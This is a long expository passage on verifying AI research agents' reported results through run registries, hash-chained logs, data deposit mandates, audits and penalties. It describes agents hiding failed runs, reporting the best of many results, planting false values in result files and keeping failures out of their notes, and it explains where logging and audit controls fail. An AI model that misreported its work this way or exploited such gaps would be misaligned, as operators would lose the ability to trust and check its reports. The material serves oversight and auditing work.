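The platform must also be independent of anyone who might want to hide a run. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) argues that instructing an agent to log its own actions isn't enough, because a faulty agent or a dishonest operator could act without logging it. Keita and Homan's program, K-Veritas, monitors an experiment from outside the researcher's code. When a run ends, even in failure, the program reports it to a separate service, and the final certificate gives the number of runs and how many the researcher kept. The service receives a hash instead of the data, so a company could take part without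 revealing its results.

K-Veritas records a run when it ends, so the count must be combined with a plan saved beforehand. Keita and Homan point out that preregistration commits a researcher to a plan but doesn't connect the published numbers to an actual run. They also acknowledge that their program can't detect experiments run without it, and that someone who controls the operating system can feed it false readings.

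An operator who rents computing time and receives reports from an agent can therefore get a nearly complete register. When a developer runs its agents on its own machines, outsiders are in a weaker position because the developer also controls the register and decides who sees it. In Dye's model, the operator's p may be close to 1 while the public's stays low.

Medical journals dealt with a similar problem by refusing to publish trials that weren't registered in advance. Keita and Homan want computer science conferences to move towards a similar requirement over three to eight years, starting with a voluntary badge. The requirement would put pressure on companies that want to publish, but not on those that prefer secrecy.

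A registration requirement also needs to specify which experiments it covers. ClinicalTrials.gov lists more than 500,000 studies, but according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, the US registration law does not cover most of them, including the earliest drug trials and feasibility studies of medical devices. A platform that exempted test runs would encourage agents to label every run a test until one produced a good result. It is simpler to register every run that produces a value for the outcome measure.

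### A shared registry of hashed experiments

A register could also stop organisations from repeating one another's failures. Tomašev and colleagues propose an execution registry to which each institution publishes hashes of the settings of every experiment it runs. An agent planning a new experiment would hash its own settings and look for a match. A match would show that someone had already run the experiment, but not what the result was. The agent could then use part of its budget to buy the details, which would pay the first institution for its failed experiment.

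Exact matching is a serious difficulty because a hash changes completely when a single character changes. "0.001" and "1e-3" don't match even though they are the same learning rate. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that language models could translate laboratories' different units and formats into a common standard. The standard would also have to specify which details count. If it includes the random seed, two laboratories that run the same experiment with different seeds won't find each other. If it leaves the seed out, twenty reruns will share one hash and look like a single run unless the registry also counts them. A registry meant to prevent duplication therefore needs a coarser description than one meant to expose selective reporting, and each entry could contain both descriptions.

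Hashes also don't fully protect secrets. A competitor could hash a thousand plausible experiments and check which ones match entries in the registry. If the institution behind a match then published nothing, the competitor could guess that the experiment had failed, just as readers assume the worst when results are withheld. Such guesses help researchers avoid wasted work, but they also give companies a reason to stay out of the registry. Limiting and recording searches would reduce the leak.

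Entries might be misleading. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an institution could log false negative results to steer rivals away from a promising idea, or run meaningless experiments to collect fees. Even a null result reported in good faith may come from contamination or faulty equipment. Tomašev and colleagues also cite evidence that records of past failures help agents avoid dead ends, but can discourage them from returning to ideas that would work under slightly different conditions. An agent that finds an entry matching its planned experiment should therefore examine the earlier experiment, and some experiments are worth repeating.

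### Cheap reruns

Registration originally restrained researchers whose experiments were expensive. Horton and colleagues (2023) considered experiments that use language models in place of human subjects. They argued that when such a study costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of registering it.

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) replies that the low cost of these experiments makes registration more necessary. The cost of recruiting and paying human subjects limits how many versions of a study a researcher can try. Experiments with AI agents lack that limit, and registration can provide another. To show how much room for choice researchers have, Vaccaro simulated an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for an arbitrary number to pull people's estimates towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and other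 settings, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies whose results agreed and presented them as evidence of a general effect.

Vaccaro's argument concerns people who experiment on AI agents, but it applies equally when an agent runs the experiments and can easily repeat them. Horton and colleagues are right that a register can't make an agent reluctant to run another experiment, but it can give readers an accurate count of the experiments run, which they can use to judge the best result.

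Suppose a platform has registered 200 runs, each testing a different change to a training method, and the agent reports one change that worked with a p-value of 0.01. On its own, this looks convincing. But if all 200 changes were useless, about two of them would still reach 0.01 by chance. Dividing the usual threshold by the number of registered runs gives

0.05 / 200 = 0.00025.

The reported result falls well short of this stricter threshold, which is valid whether or not the tests are independent.

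With the correction, an effect must be about 3.7 standard errors from zero to count as significant, up from about 2. Each run would need roughly 2.6 times as much data to have the same 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. It often takes less data to treat the 200 runs as a search, register the most promising change as a single new experiment, and test it on fresh data at the ordinary threshold of 0.05.

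Someone must also decide which runs to count. Counting runs from an unrelated project would make the threshold needlessly strict, while an agent could keep it lenient by splitting one question into twenty smaller ones. The platform can record that an agent made 200 runs, but the operator may have to judge how many are relevant to the reported claim.

### Registering after looking

A researcher can explore widely and then register only the version that worked. Vaccaro therefore proposes a registration form on which researchers report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and whether early results influenced the hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts isn't necessarily wrong, but readers should know about it. Researchers must also state that data collection hasn't begun. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie on the form.

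With agents, the platform can supply the history of earlier runs without asking for it. If an agent registers a hypothesis at noon and the platform lists forty runs on the same data that morning, the reader can treat the new test as confirmation only if it uses different data. Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents decided which tests to count after looking at the data. The platform could address this problem by also locking the outcome data until the agent has registered its analysis.

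A lock is less useful for data that already exist elsewhere. An operator can explore a public dataset on a laptop, then give the task to a new agent on a registered platform with a prompt that points to the right answer. The agent's model may also have been trained on text about a well-known dataset. In either case, the registration date doesn't prove that the agent didn't know what to expect. The safest test uses data collected after registration, which a new simulation or training run can usually produce quickly.

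### Registers too long to read

An agent can add entries to a register faster than anyone can read them. It could use that volume to hide things, because if it registers a prediction for every possible outcome, one of them will always come true.

Agents could read the entries on people's behalf, but they too can only handle so much text. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent had to read its entire research log at the start of every session. On long projects, the log grew beyond what the agent could effectively attend to. The researchers then had the agent write a compact summary of what it had learned, which it read along with the log and rewrote from time to time. The summary helps the agent continue its work, but because the agent chooses what goes into it, it could again report selectively.

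A platform can produce a safer summary by counting runs. For each question, it could print one line with the number of runs started, finished and reported, and the average and best scores. Readers would then need to open individual entries only when the numbers looked odd, such as when an agent had finished 200 runs and reported three. They could also use the counts to spot an agent that had registered many predictions to be sure of getting one right.

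### Exploratory work

Much research begins without a hypothesis to register. An agent may notice something odd in a chart and investigate it, and a rule against this would prevent some discoveries. Vaccaro's form allows exploration as long as the researcher labels it and keeps it separate from tests of hypotheses fixed in advance. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) applies this to an agent that chooses its own topics. The agent saves its plans before running the experiments that use them and marks whether each claim is exploratory.

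The agent labels its own claims as exploratory or confirmed, but the platform can check the labels. If no earlier plan contains a claim, the claim is exploratory, whatever the agent calls it. The platform can register and count runs automatically without requiring a hypothesis, so the agent can still explore freely. The agent needs a plan only for claims it presents as confirmed.

Some projects fall between the two, because each experiment depends on the last. Vaccaro suggests registering the decision rules in advance. For example, a researcher could commit to choosing harder questions if accuracy in a pilot study is above 90%, and to giving the model more context if it is below 20%. An agent can follow such rules exactly, and the platform can check that it did. The rules are harder to write when nobody can foresee the early results. The agent then has to finish exploring, register what it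 thinks it has found, and test it on new data. If nobody can collect new data, as with the records of a single historical event, the finding remains exploratory.

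## Compulsory deposit of data, code and logs

A register can show that an agent made 200 runs, but readers need the data, code and logs to check what happened in any of them. Journals can either accept a human scientist's promise to send such material to anyone who asks, or refuse to publish the paper until the scientist has placed it in an archive. Researchers have tested both policies by trying to obtain the data themselves.

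### Promises to share

In 2006 Wicherts and colleagues reported that they had requested the data behind 141 articles in American Psychological Association journals. The authors had signed an agreement to share their data for reanalysis, but 73% had not done so after six months.

Tedersoo, Küngas and colleagues (2021), in *Data sharing practices and data availability upon request differ across scientific disciplines*, checked 875 papers in *Nature* and *Science* and requested data for 310 papers whose data they could not otherwise get. They received data for 39.4% of these, were refused for 19.4%, and got no reply for 41.3%, even after two reminders. They obtained data for 42.3% of the papers that included a promise to share on request and 38.3% of those that did not, a gap so small that it could easily be chance.

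Gabelica and colleagues had even less success in 2022, when they requested data from 1,792 papers whose authors had said they were willing to share it. Only 123 (6.9%) sent usable data, according to *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research*. *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours* reports that 86% of the requests went unanswered, so few authors openly refused. Journal policy may explain part of the difference between the two studies, since these papers came from BioMed Central journals, while *Nature* and *Science* have strict data policies.

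A journal's rule achieves little if nobody checks that authors follow it. Savage and Vickers (2009), in *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals*, asked ten authors for data that their journals required them to share. Three didn't reply, two had email addresses that no longer worked, and four refused, even after a reminder of the rule. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* compared trials from before and after medical journals began asking authors for data-sharing statements. Researchers obtained data for two of 65 trials in each period. Five of the later trials offered data on request, but none of the five teams answered the researchers' requests.

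In 2013, Vines and colleagues compared journals' data-archiving policies using papers that all contained the same type of genetic analysis. Some journals required authors to archive their data and state in the paper where to find it. The odds of finding data online were almost 1,000 times higher for these journals than for journals with no policy. The study was small, so the exact figure is uncertain, and strict journals may attract authors who are already willing to share. But journals that only recommended archiving did only slightly better than those with no policy, which suggests that the requirement mattered.

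The wording of the requirement matters too. The journal PLOS ONE has required a statement about data since March 2014 and prefers authors to use a public archive. *Data sharing in PLOS ONE* (Federer, Belter and colleagues, 2018) examined 47,593 of the journal's papers and found that only about 20% of the statements pointed to a public archive. More often, authors wrote that the data were in the paper or its supplement, and it was unclear whether those data were complete.

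### Deposit in genomics and structural biology

At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, the leaders of the Human Genome Project agreed that laboratories would post any assembled stretch of more than 1,000 DNA letters within 24 hours, which left no time to analyse or patent it first. The main funders, including the NIH and Britain's Wellcome Trust, made rapid release a condition of their grants for large-scale sequencing, so a laboratory that withheld its data could lose its funding.

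Journals also enforced deposit by asking for an accession number, which an archive issues when it receives a dataset. An editor can check the number in seconds, but nobody can check a promise to share data until someone asks for the data. Structural biologists likewise need an entry in the Protein Data Bank before they can publish a structure. Each field also agreed on shared archives and standard formats, so authors and readers knew where to deposit and find data.

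In Pham-Kanter and colleagues' 2013 survey of American life scientists, 90% said they always deposited data in an outside archive when required. Among geneticists who had to deposit data from genome-wide studies, which search the whole genome for variants linked to a disease, 96% said they had complied. These figures are self-reported, and researchers who broke the rules seldom faced sanctions. When asked what had encouraged sharing, 65% named NIH policies and 35% named journals' policies, perhaps because scientists can switch journals more easily than funders.

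Shome, MacKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance, Challenges, and Possible Solutions for Sharing Proteomics Data*, note that proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, has no data-deposit mandate like the one in genomics. A leading paper may use four or five techniques, but its authors often deposit the data from only one and offer the rest on request. They may also leave out descriptions of the samples, without which the data are useless. The lack of a mandate probably doesn't fully explain these gaps, because protein data come in many formats, while a DNA sequence is a string of letters.

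### Protected first use

Scientists accepted deposit more readily when it did not let others beat them to their next paper. Researchers in NIH-funded genome-wide studies had to deposit their data promptly, but for 12 months only they and their collaborators could publish work based on it. Pham-Kanter and colleagues found that 77% of those who deposited data submitted their first paper within that period. The Protein Data Bank gives similar protection by hiding new structures before release.

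Both arrangements make other scientists wait. During the NIH's protected period, outsiders could examine the data but could not publish what they found, even if they noticed something useful first. Celera's genes suggest that such delays can have lasting effects, although Celera's restrictions were tighter than the NIH's.

A year would be far too long for agents. It gives a human team time to analyse its data and write a paper, which an agent can do in hours. A few weeks might be enough for most projects, with longer periods for data that took years to collect. The protection should end on a fixed date, or an operator could extend it by never publishing.

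### What an agent should deposit

Tedersoo and colleagues found that, among researchers who declined to share data and were asked why, 29.2% said they had no time to look for it and 27.7% said they had lost it. Neither reason applies to an agent whose software saves its log as it works and can send a copy to an archive when the project ends. Another 23.1% cited privacy and legal concerns, which would remain.

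Even so, developers of research agents rarely release complete records. *Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 systems and found that developers had released code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. A log records what a system did in a particular run, which its code alone does not show.

A sufficient deposit would contain the following:

| Item | What a reader can learn from it |
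|---|---|
| Every run, including those that crashed or that the agent abandoned | How many attempts there were, and how the reported result compares with the rest |
| The data, code and versions of all software libraries | Whether the analysis works and gives the same answer |
| Random seeds and settings | Whether a particular run gives the same result again |
| The model's name and version, with the full text of prompts and replies | What the operator asked for and what the model answered |
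| A record of every human intervention | How much people guided the work |
| A link from each reported number to its output file | Whether the number belongs to the experiment that the report names |

Deposits need to include the full text of prompts and replies, which Vaccaro recommends archiving because a company can change a model without changing its version name. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) adds that a record of which model did which task could help if researchers later discover a bias in one of the models. Final results should depend as little as possible on asking the model again, since it may give a different answer each time.

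Software versions matter because a missing library can stop an analysis from running. In one study, researchers tried to run 10,388 published biomedical notebooks (files that combine code with its results) after installing the software that each one listed. Only 1,203 ran without error, and 879 gave the original result. Missing or unusable libraries were the most common cause of failure.

The deposit can also include the agent's own notes. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which describes four attempts at autonomous research, advises researchers to log everything. The project's agents were told to write a new entry for each session and never to delete, overwrite or summarise an old one. Such instructions are a weak safeguard, however, because an agent can ignore them.

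The system in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* comes close to a full deposit. Its records contain every human input, each request to an outside model along with its reply and cost, and a list of file hashes. One command regenerates the reported numbers, tables and figures without using AI. The system produced five papers this way on a single laptop, so such a deposit doesn't require expensive equipment.

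### The notebook in K-Dense BYOK

K-Dense BYOK ("bring your own keys") is a free research assistant that runs on a scientist's own computer with a model the scientist chooses. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the assistant keeps two records. The agent writes a notebook of its hypotheses, methods, observations and decisions. It can correct an entry only by adding a new one, and the old entry stays visible with a line through it.

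The application writes the second record, a log of everything the agent does. Each line lists the tool the agent used, the time, the model and the files it read or changed, with a hash of each file. The agent has no tool for writing to this log. If an agent draws a figure, describes it in the notebook and later redraws it after fixing a bug, the figure file's hash changes and the application marks the notebook's reference as out of date.

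The application also labels each link between an action and a file to show how certain the link is. A link is "observed" if the application detected the change, "inferred" if another action could have caused the change, and "declared" if the agent's report is the only evidence.

The log still doesn't record random seeds, software versions or jobs on rented remote machines, all of which a full deposit needs. In a test on 20 research tasks, K-Dense BYOK's results always came with a list of the software used, while those of two competing products never did. However, the agent had written these lists itself. Brueckner and colleagues, who all work for the company, also ran and scored the test.

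The paper's title calls the notebook "hash-chained", but the system it describes hashes each file separately and does not link the entries to one another. The log is an ordinary text file in the project folder, and the agent can run commands with the same permissions as the researcher. Either of them could therefore probably edit the log without leaving a trace in it.

### What hash-chaining can prove

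A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Suppose an agent tests a training method in twenty runs, and the first gives 31% false answers.

1. The software writes an entry with the first result and computes the entry's hash.
2. The second entry contains the second result and the hash of the first entry.
3. The third entry contains the hash of the second, and so on. The last hash therefore depends on all twenty entries.
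4. The software sends the last hash to an outside organisation, which stores it with the date.

If someone later changes the first result from 31% to 21%, the hash of that entry will no longer match the copy in the second entry. A person who controls the log can repair the chain by recomputing every hash, but the new final hash won't match the copy held outside the log. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that without an outside copy, the last entry is particularly easy to change undetected, because no later entry contains its hash. In an agent's log, that entry may well contain the final result.

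The outside copy proves that nobody has changed the entries since the organisation received the hash, but not that the log was complete or true at that time. If the agent never records a bad run, the chain continues from the run before it. If the agent records 24% when the real result was 31%, the chain preserves the false figure. The table shows what each safeguard would reveal.

| What someone does | Chain alone | Chain and outside copy of the last hash | Chain, outside copy and independent record of runs |
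|---|---|---|---|
| Edits an old entry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edits an old entry and recomputes the later hashes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves out a run | No | No | Yes |
| Records a false result | No | No | Only if the independent record includes results |

An experiment by Dai and colleagues, reported in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), supports this distinction. They made 28 omissions and false entries in a log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain on that log revealed none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

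Zhao also proves a more general limit. Suppose an agent makes twenty runs in one possible history and twenty-one in another, but leaves the same log of twenty runs in both. An auditor who has only the log can't tell the two histories apart by any method, and so must call the claim that the log is complete undecidable. Disproving the claim is easier, since it takes only one billing record from the computing provider for a twenty-first run that belongs to the project.

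Operators can compare an agent's log with records that the agent does not write, such as computing bills. They can also make it harder for the agent to act without leaving a record. Keita and Homan's version of K-Veritas for agents places a recorder between the agent and its tools, and an action covered by the rules cannot take effect until the recorder has saved an entry. Like the original program, this version misses experiments that someone runs without it.

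Several developers of tamper-evident logs acknowledge these limits. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) states that completeness is not one of its goals, and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a stored hash doesn't prove a record is truthful. An operator who advertises "tamper-proof logs" may still have left out every failed run.

### Volume, secrets and personal data

A deposit can contain far more than anyone will read. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* warns that excessive logging makes important messages hard to find, and recommends just enough output to interpret results and errors. But a later investigator may need the omitted details. An operator can keep the full log and add a short index with one line for each run.

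Checking that a large log is intact is less of a problem. Hashes arranged in a tree let a reader verify one entry without downloading the others. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof.

Companies may object that logs reveal trade secrets. Keita and Homan propose a minimum deposit of final scores, times, random seeds and versions of the main software, with further details optional. That would protect a company's methods, but readers couldn't rerun the experiment. A company can also withhold a file and deposit its hash, so that a court or an auditor who is later shown the file can confirm that it is the original. *Agent Flight Recorder* uses a related method, encrypting the contents of each entry so that the owner can reveal them one at a time. The owner still chooses which entries to reveal, so an auditor should choose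 them instead.

Personal data are harder to protect, because removing names may not be enough to hide people's identities. Shome and colleagues describe a study that used small variations in the proteins of 42 people to match samples taken at different times, and 89% of the comparisons were correct. For data that would be useless without identifying details, they recommend archives that admit only authorised researchers. An agent's log may also contain passwords, since an agent working from a researcher's account can often read the credentials stored there. Software can remove these before deposit, but it should mark each removal so that readers don't mistake it for a gap in the work.

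Readers should also be cautious about the written reasoning in a log. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes another tamper-evident recorder, guarantees only what the system observed the agent do, not what the model "thought". Brueckner and colleagues built their log from observed actions partly because a model's account of its own reasoning is unreliable. An agent might write that it dropped a dataset because of missing values, when the poor score had also influenced the choice. The reasoning is still worth depositing because it may contain an admission, like Fable 5's remark about fishing for checkpoints. But the absence of an admission is only weak evidence that the agent did nothing wrong.

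### Who should hold the archive

An operator that keeps its own archive can delete it, restrict access or lose it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* notes that even with an append-only log, readers still have to trust the organisation under scrutiny if that organisation runs the log. Keita and Homan want an independent non-profit to maintain the standard and several services to be able to certify results, so that no single service can decide which research counts.

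Websites already rely on a comparable system, called Certificate Transparency. A web browser uses a digital certificate to check that it has reached the real site. Issuers record these certificates in public logs that can only be added to. Major browsers reject certificates without proof of logging, so issuers have a strong reason to take part, much as biologists deposit data because they need an accession number to publish. *Right to History* proposes the same kind of log for agents' actions.

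A public log of hashes is cheap to run but doesn't preserve the data, so someone must also pay to store the files and keep them readable. Tedersoo and colleagues estimate that publicly available data disappeared at a rate of 3.5% a year, compared with 5.9% for data available from authors on request. At those rates, half of the public data would be gone after about 20 years, and half of the data available on request after about 12. Deposit slows the loss, but preventing it requires lasting funding for the archive.

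### Rules at journals and conferences

Keita and Homan, whose paper includes an example from October 2026, write that no major computer science conference had a way to check that a paper's numbers came from an actual run. NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, asks authors to complete a checklist about their methods, but an author who invented the results could tick every box. The Association for Computing Machinery awards badges to papers whose code works, but participation is optional, and code can work without having produced the published numbers.

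Optional review of code has had limited success. Keita and Homan cite a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at four leading security conferences. It found that 40% of the papers came with code or other materials, and only 44% of those materials ran successfully. Committees to evaluate the materials made no statistically significant difference to how often authors supplied them or whether the materials worked.

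These findings cover computer science but not journals in other fields. Luo and colleagues observed in 2025 that journals and conferences mainly judged the finished manuscript, sometimes with its code. They called for access to agents' logs as well. Such access would also help reviewers detect errors that aren't visible in the paper.

A journal could adapt the rule that worked in genomics by requiring an accession number for the agent's complete log before sending a paper to reviewers. The archive would issue one only after checking that the required files were present, the hash chain was intact and the number of runs matched the computing provider's record. The journal could allow a short period of protected first use and restrict access to personal data, but would not accept a promise to supply the log on request.

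The law is unlikely to fill the gap soon. Zhao notes that the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Many research agents may fall outside that category. The rule also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, so a company's log could comply without showing how many experiments its agent ran.

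## Audits of the work behind a report

An agent's archived records are useful only once someone compares them with the report. This takes far more work than archiving them, so operators need to know how much more an auditor finds with the records than with the report alone. One study measured this for clinical trials and another for papers written by agents.

### Patient records at a medical journal

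*False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) describes an editor's checks of all 526 randomised trials submitted to the medical journal between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, the authors also supplied a spreadsheet with a row of measurements for each patient. Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" if its false data seemed bad enough to force a retraction had it already been published.

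| | Trials | False data found | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patient records | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Summaries only | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

A typical paper gives the averages and spreads of about five measurements taken before treatment, but the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. Carlisle coloured repeated values, looked for copied sequences, examined the last digits of numbers and recalculated the published statistics. In one trial of 536 patients, Carlisle found copied blocks only after sorting the rows by age, height and weight.

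Summaries do allow one statistical check. Random assignment should produce groups that are similar at the start, but not more similar than chance would plausibly make them. Of the 73 trials with false data, 61 showed nothing unusual on this check.

The 44% and 2% are not a fair comparison because Carlisle did not choose at random which authors to ask for spreadsheets. Until March 2019 the journal requested them only for suspicious trials, and then it began asking all authors from the seven countries that submitted the most. Comparing all submissions before and after that change largely avoids the problem, and the share with detected false data still rose from 4% (12 of 314) to 29% (61 of 212). A different mix of countries can't explain the whole increase, because among trials from mainland China alone the number rose from 4 of 47 to 23 of 49.

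The study has no independent measure of the truth. Carlisle made every judgement alone, knowing who the authors were, and calls this the paper's most important problem. "False" also covered wrong calculations, and the journal published two of these trials after the authors corrected what seemed to be honest mistakes. Carlisle also missed the repeated sequences in one trial until its paper's fourth revision, when the authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

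### The same comparison for agents' papers

Luo and colleagues assembled 200 agent-run projects for each of four flaws, half known to have the flaw and half known not to. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well. Its accuracy was 51% with the paper alone, about chance, and 74% with the logs and code.

| Flaw | Detected from the paper | Detected with logs and code | False alarms from the paper | False alarms with logs and code |
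|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of datasets | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Training on the test data | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of measures | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Reporting the best of many test results | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

The auditor found best-of-many reporting hardest to detect, even with the records, though they doubled its success.

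False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than one would expect from the 74%, because half of the test projects were flawed. If only ten papers in a hundred had a flaw, an auditor with these rates would catch about eight and wrongly flag 27 of the other 90, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct.

Other features of the test probably made it easier than a real audit. The instructions told the auditor which flaw to look for. When a flaw was rare or absent in the agents' own work, Luo and colleagues inserted it into the code and changed the logs to match, so both contained evidence of it. An agent that hides a result may leave a less helpful log. The test also covered only two research systems and one auditor, which newer models have long since overtaken. A current model might do better with the records, but it still couldn't learn about a discarded run from a paper that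 doesn't mention it.

### Tracing a number to its source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a narrower claim checker that doesn't use a language model. It checks whether a number in a paper comes from the result that the paper describes. Most unsupported numbers in their sample were real values from the wrong place, so searching the files for each number would have accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported ones.

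The checker works through a paper as follows:

1. It extracts every number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, along with the surrounding words or the table's row and column labels.
2. It searches the agent's result files for values that round to that number. It ignores the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, because a number typed there doesn't show that an experiment produced it.
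3. It scores each candidate by how many words its label shares with the text around the number.
4. It repeats the search with ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers in the same sentence. For 0.8749, the decoys include 0.8747 and 0.8751.
5. It certifies the number if the best score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's score.

The score in the third step is

shared words / (√(different words in both) × √(words in the paper's text)).

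If the paper's text has nine relevant words and the label has four, with three in both, there are ten different words in total. The score is 3 / (√10 × √9), or about 0.32.

One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 in a result file under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", scored the match 0.38 and certified it because no decoy scored as high. Another paper gave 0.1000 as an experimental result. That value occurred 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify it. Human annotators agreed with both decisions.

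The word score catches real numbers with the wrong label, and the decoy test catches wrong numbers that happen to resemble something in a large file. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested values they knew were wrong, the word score alone let through 18.9% of them, compared with 1.3% after they added the decoy test.

Human annotators found a proper source for 78 of the 85 numbers that the checker certified (92%), but also for 80 of the 126 that it did not (63%). An operator who treated "not verified" as "false" would therefore be wrong about most of the uncertified numbers. Many of the numbers the checker missed came from sentences that reported several results at once, or from tables of similar values where the decoys matched equally well. The sample deliberately included extra certified numbers, and the checker certified only about 23% across all the papers.

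Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, had the opposite weakness. It recognised 95% of the properly sourced numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. In a part of the sample that nobody used to tune either method, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were properly sourced. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using a language model to decide which of the remaining numbers a person should examine first.

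The checker's results also raise a doubt about audits that look only at a paper's main findings. It certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's, although the benchmark's judge had rated Opus almost as highly as Sol. The judge applied only two or three traceability questions to each paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that Opus reported its headline results more carefully than the rest. An auditor can guard against this by checking numbers chosen at random from the whole paper.

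A certified number can still be misleading, because the experiment behind it may be badly designed or the agent may have picked the number from twenty runs. The agent also writes its own result files, so it could save an invented value under a convincing label. The checker is best at catching accidental mix-ups. Operators could prevent many of these by having software, instead of the agent, copy values from the result files into the report.

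### How many reports to audit

An operator can't inspect every report closely. Carlisle spent more than 24 hours on one spreadsheet. But an occasional audit can discourage hiding if the penalty is large enough. Hiding a result stops paying on average when

audit rate × detection rate × penalty > gain from hiding.

Suppose an audit detects 80% of hidden results and the penalty is ten times the gain. The left side is then eight times the gain multiplied by the audit rate, so the operator must audit just over one report in eight.

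This condition leaves out false alarms. If audits also punish some honest reports, honesty becomes less attractive, and the formula must use the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate instead of the detection rate alone. The table applies the corrected formula to Luo and colleagues' results, again with a penalty of ten times the gain.

| Audit | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of reports to audit |
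|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 80% | 0% | More than 12.5% |
| All four flaws, with logs and code | 78% | 30% | More than 21% |
| Best-of-many reporting, with logs and code | 67% | 27% | More than 25% |
| Best-of-many reporting, from the paper alone | 32% | 25% | Impossible, even if the operator audits every report |

In the last row, an agent is nearly as likely to be punished for an honest report as for a selective one. Even if every report were audited, the penalty would have to be more than 14 times the gain to deter selective reporting. Auditing the records can therefore deter it at a penalty that would be too small if auditors saw only the paper. If a person confirmed each alarm before any penalty, the required audit rate would fall further.

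Operators should choose some of the reports they audit at random. Until March 2019, Carlisle's journal requested spreadsheets only for suspicious trials, and it found few of the problems that routine requests later uncovered. Obvious warning signs can also mislead. In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied, papers that failed the integrity check came from longer runs than those that passed (a median of 9.2 hours, compared with 2.3). But the link disappeared once they accounted for the agent and the task, so auditing the longest runs would mostly pick out the slower agents.

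### What counts as a penalty for an agent

A fine or a damaged reputation does not directly deter an agent. An operator can put a threat in the prompt, but it will work only if training has made the model respond to such threats. A more dependable penalty has to affect how developers train models, which agents operators choose, or how much the operator has to pay.

In training, the penalty is a lower score. In the earlier example, a report that successfully hid a failure scored 1 and one that admitted it scored 0.3, so the gain from hiding was 0.7. A penalty of ten times that gain is 7, which would lower the score from 1 to −6. To deter hiding by auditing one report in eight, the developer would have to score a detected omission below −6.

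Training against audits discourages only the omissions that the auditor detects. A model could learn to leave failures out of its notes as well as its report, which would make later audits less effective. This training is safer when software outside the agent's control keeps the log.

Operators can also penalize an agent by rejecting its result or no longer using it. Rejecting a result keeps it from misleading anyone, but it is a weak deterrent because it only takes away what the agent gained by hiding. The penalty then equals the gain, and the condition can't hold because neither the audit rate nor the detection rate can exceed 1. Dropping a model from a whole category of work costs its developer future sales, which gives the developer a reason to train the next version differently.

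The third possibility is to make the operator liable. A research company might have to refund its client, or a laboratory might lose a grant, if an audit found that its agent had left out failed runs. Liability gives operators a reason to check reports before passing them on, but it is less effective if they can take a rejected report elsewhere. Carlisle found that about a third of the trials with false data later appeared in print, three of them in *Anaesthesia* and the rest in other journals. Editors of anaesthesia journals had no official forum for warning one another.

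Deterrence matters less for accidental errors. An agent that doesn't know it has copied the wrong number can't weigh the gain against the risk of being caught, although penalties in training might still teach a model to check its figures. Audits help with these errors mainly by letting someone correct the report.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

When the developer decides what the public learns, the auditor needs access to the company. The most extensive recent example is METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment,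 though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It considered this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

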